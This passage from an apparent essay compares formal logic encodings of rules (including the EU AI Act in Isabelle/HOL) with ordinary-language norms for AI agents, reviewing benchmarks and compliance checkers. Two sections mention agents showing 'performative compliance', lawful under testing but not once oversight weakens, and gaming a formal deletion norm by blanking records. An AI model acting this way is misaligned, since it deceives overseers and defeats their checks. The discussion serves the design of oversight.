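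AgenticRei also uses little of the logic in the earlier sections. Its obligations are database entries, much like the propositions on a neighbourhood model's list, and the published design doesn't derive one from another. It does reason about categories, so a prohibition on reading protected health information also covers treatment plans, genetic test results and any record type later added to the category. This is a useful form of monotonicity, since reading a treatment plan implies reading health information.

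The same matching is riskier for permissions. If an agent may read all health records, anyone who classifies a new type of record as a health record also gives the agent permission to read it, even if nobody has considered whether the agent should have access.

### The EU AI Act in a theorem prover

Laws are a harder test for formal logic than a company's policies, which are short and whose writers can say what they meant. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should comply with laws because, in a democracy, laws come from a public and accountable process. They treat the level of assurance as an open design choice between probabilistic specifications and formal guarantees.

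In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lara Lawniczak and Christoph Benzmüller examined what a logic would need to represent the Act. They then encoded parts of it in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs.

| Feature | Example from the Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations, prohibitions, permissions | a ban on certain manipulative AI systems | encoded, and automated reasoning worked |
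| Contrary-to-duty obligations | a provider must correct or withdraw a high-risk system that breaks the rules | encoded in Carmo and Jones's logic |
| Duties of particular agents | providers must have a quality management system | partly encoded |
| Beliefs | a provider has "reason to consider" that its system breaks the rules | not tried |
| Time | an importer must verify a system before putting it on the market | not tried |
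| Exceptions | police may use live face recognition if it is "strictly necessary" for certain aims | not tried |
| Vagueness | "to the extent to which" | not tried |

An automated prover showed that a sample system was prohibited under Article 5. When Lawniczak and Benzmüller left out some of the facts, a second tool correctly found a counterexample.

Duties of particular agents caused more trouble. For a STIT logic that included time, the second tool found no model, presumably because all the models are infinite, so it couldn't confirm that the logic was consistent. Lawniczak and Benzmüller added agents to Carmo and Jones's logic in two ways. Giving each type of agent its own obligation operator worked for contrary-to-duty cases, but the tool found no models with more than two worlds. A single operator that takes the agent as an input was more flexible, but it handled contrary-to-duty cases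 poorly and yielded only one-world models.

The published code also differs from the law in two places. Article 20 requires a provider to act if it considers, or has reason to consider, that its system breaks the rules. In the code, the duty depends on whether the system actually breaks them. A provider with no way of knowing about a fault would therefore violate the encoded rule but not the Act.

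The other difference is that the article bans certain systems that score people on their social behaviour, whoever uses them, while the code bans them only when they are used by public authorities or on their behalf. The extra condition probably comes from an earlier draft of the Act. It would let a private company's scoring system pass the encoded check. The theorem prover can't detect either mistake, because the encoded rules are consistent and its deductions from them are correct.

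### The case for ordinary language

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that most of this work is unnecessary. Earlier legal scholars assumed that computers couldn't interpret open-ended language, so they imagined programmers hard-coding a small, fixed set of legal rules. Frontier models can already reason about laws as written, with "no translation into computer code required". An agent could also search for the laws that apply, track changes to them and consult a human lawyer in hard cases.

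The AI Act results support this argument. Beliefs, time, exceptions and vague terms each seem to need an additional logic, as well as a way to combine it with the others. A capable reader can understand a sentence that involves all of them. Rules in ordinary language can also apply to situations that no programmer foresaw.

O'Keefe and colleagues give modest evidence for models' legal ability. On one set of legal tests, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, but models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that models invent sources and sometimes fail to follow simple rules. But they claim that, as AI progresses, agents will be able to analyse the law reasonably well by the time they can do any computer-based task as well as a human expert.

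An agent may also understand a law and still not obey it. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully during tests and differently once oversight weakens. This is a reason to use a checker that doesn't rely on the agent's own interpretation of its duties.

### How well models apply rules

In tests, the newest models still often make mistakes when applying written rules involves long calculations. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) gave models the details of US taxpayers and the official instructions for filling in tax forms. When GPT-6 worked out the returns directly, with web search, it got 66% of them entirely right. Claude Opus 5.5 got 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 got 48%.

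The researchers also had the models translate the instructions into a program, which then calculated the returns. GPT-6's first program got 95% of the 2025 returns right, and all of them after corrections based on a separate set of sample returns. Opus 5.5's first program got 52.5% right, which was worse than its direct answers, but ordinary debugging against the samples raised its score to 95%. Opus, at least, needed the samples to translate the instructions successfully.

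These results may not carry over to norms such as "delete only with approval". Han and colleagues chose tax forms because the forms' instructions need much less interpretation than statutes. Errors were concentrated in long chains of calculation, whereas the deletion norm involves no arithmetic.

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit of translation depends on the task. It compared direct answers with programs in Prolog, a logic programming language, on difficult cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, calculated airline baggage fees correctly in 6% of cases when it answered directly and in 86% when it wrote a program with worked examples to follow. On yes-or-no questions about tax law, its direct answers scored 70 out of 100 and its programs scored 29. The scores are uncertain because there were only 30 such questions, but the gap is large.

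How a model accesses the rules also affects its accuracy. In a follow-up paper, *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) put the tax statute in a file that models could search, instead of including the whole text in the prompt. GPT-5.2's accuracy on difficult tax calculations rose from 30% to 60%, but the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, fell from 34% to 11%.

### Does "must" mislead a model?

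A model that reads norms in ordinary language also has to recognise which sentences express an obligation. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (Park, Lee and Choi, 2025) tested whether models rely on words such as "must" instead of the meaning of the sentence. The study used 445 items from a collection about duties and 445 from a collection of everyday situations that the researchers treated as involving no obligation. Models judged each item with and without "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to".

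GPT-4o classified 2% of the everyday items as expressing an obligation when these words were absent and 98% when they were present. People also responded to the words, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), their average for everyday items rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

The main prompt asked whether a sentence was "deontic", and arguably any sentence with "must" is. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether the sentence required compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and two other models answered yes for almost none of the everyday items, with or without the keyword. Other models still showed the bias. In a further test with 110 scenarios where someone could not fulfil an obligation, adding the keywords made little difference to whether models answered that the person still had to comply.

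The bias is also fairly easy to reduce. With four labelled examples and an instruction to reason first, models found an obligation in an average of 28% of everyday items containing these words, down from 88%. The models in the study are now old, so the results are weak evidence about GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.1. They are still a reason for a company to test how an agent separates its binding rules from advice that happens to contain "must".

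Checking compliance also requires knowing what evidence would reveal a violation. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests open-weight models on the Wason selection task, a classic psychological puzzle. In one example, a guard must unlock a door if it is sunny. The model chooses which of four cases to investigate: a sunny day, a rainy day, a guard unlocking the door and a guard leaving. Only the sunny day and the guard leaving could reveal a violation. Two Qwen3 models and the larger of two OpenAI models chose correctly. Llama 3.3 70B chose the sunny day and the guard unlocking the door, who has broken no rule whatever the weather. An auditor who made this mistake would review approved deletions and overlook unapproved ones.

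Models may also state obligations less clearly in their own writing. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) reports that in fiction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used words such as "must" and "have to" 9.7 times per 10,000 words, compared with 25.7 for contemporary human writers. When giving advice, all eleven models in the study used such words less often than people did. The study didn't cover policy drafting, but it is worth checking that a model's summary of a rulebook hasn't changed "must" to "consider".

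### Letting models write the formal norms

If models can translate rules into logic, formal norms take much less work to write, but it is hard to know whether a translation is right. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes a strict criterion: the text and the formal policy must allow the same actions in every situation the system can reach. The paper notes that existing tools typically leave the translation to a language model and don't validate the result.

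*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses a weaker test called coverage, which checks that each requirement in the text has at least one formal rule. This catches omissions, but a rule can still misstate the requirement it covers. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into rules for an agent's tool calls and analyses those rules before anyone uses them to control the agent. The analysis can reveal internal flaws such as contradictions, but rules without such flaws may still differ from what the company meant.

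Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, found a way to locate misreadings without a correct answer to compare against. They had nine frontier models formalise ten provisions of EU law, including Article 5 of the AI Act. A language model matched the concepts across versions, and a solver searched for cases on which two versions gave different verdicts. About half of the 304 pairs with enough concepts in common disagreed on at least one case. Pairs that shared more of their structure didn't disagree on fewer cases.

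One of these cases concerned a police system that infers people's race from their faces. Four formalisations prohibited it and four allowed it. They differed over a clause about "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In four of them, the clause exempted any such use by the police, while the other four also required that the data had been lawfully acquired. Legal commentators disagree about the same clause, so the solver had found a real ambiguity in the law, which a lawyer has to resolve.

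This method would also work for a company's rules. Suppose two models translate "delete records only with the manager's approval" into logic. One translation requires approval for the particular record, and the other accepts any approval from the manager. The solver would produce a case in which the manager approves deleting record 1 and the agent deletes record 2. Without reading any logic, the manager can say whether that should count as a violation.

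Comparing translations does not, however, reveal an error that they all share. In a provision on unfair contract terms, Vernie and Grabmair found two formalisations that gave different verdicts but shared a mistake about when a term counts as individually negotiated. They found the mistake by inspecting the formalisations, because the solver reports only disagreements. Reference versions written by people can also be wrong. Han and colleagues sampled 50 lines of the tax forms and compared a model's code with the human-written code. They proved the two equivalent for 43 lines and found counterexamples for the other seven. Six were due to errors in the model's code. The seventh was due to an error in the human-written code, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 specified in the instructions.

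### Ordinary language for the agent, a formal norm for the checker

A company can use ordinary language to guide the agent and a formal norm to define what counts as a violation. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) connects the two in an in-car assistant. One policy requires the assistant to close all windows that are open more than 20% when it turns on the air conditioning. A language model translates this into a rule that specifies the threshold, the action to take and where to read the window positions. If the four windows are open 25%, 100%, 0% and 10%, the rule produces one duty to close the driver's window and another to close the front passenger's. The assistant receives both duties as text, along with the readings that produced them, so it doesn't have to apply the threshold itself.

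In this design, a language model translates the policy at the start of each conversation, when a person has little opportunity to review the translation. If it is wrong, the assistant receives the wrong duties. A company whose rules rarely change can translate them once and test the translation before the agent uses it.

The two versions can also give different results for the same event. Suppose the manager approves a deletion by phone, and the agent goes ahead. The agent has followed its written instructions, but a checker that looks for an entry in the approval system will record a violation. The company should keep that record, because otherwise whether a violation occurred would depend on how someone later interpreted the instructions. But it should use the written instructions to judge whether the agent deserves blame. It should also tell the agent in advance that only logged approvals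 count, which would prevent most such conflicts.

Vague terms require a different compromise. No log records whether the use of face recognition was "strictly necessary", but a formal norm can require an authorised officer to record this judgement before the use begins. A checker can easily confirm that the record exists, but it will report compliance even if the officer was wrong. Someone still has to review the officer's decisions against the wording of the law.

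An agent might also learn to satisfy only the formal norm. Hernandez Delgado argues that a capable agent optimising for the letter of a law will look for the nearest strategy that the wording doesn't block. If the formal deletion norm covers only delete commands, the agent could instead overwrite every field of a record with blanks. The instruction "don't destroy customer data without approval" prohibits this, and a model that understands the instruction should recognise that. The written instruction must therefore bind the agent even where the formal norm doesn't apply, and a log without formal violations doesn't prove that the agent followed its instructions.

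Formal norms are most useful when a violation depends on facts that a log can record, such as whether an approval came before a deletion or a report arrived on time. These norms take little effort to formalise, and a checker can apply them the same way every time. When a violation depends on judgement, a checker can confirm only that someone made the judgement, and the rule in ordinary language remains the better standard.
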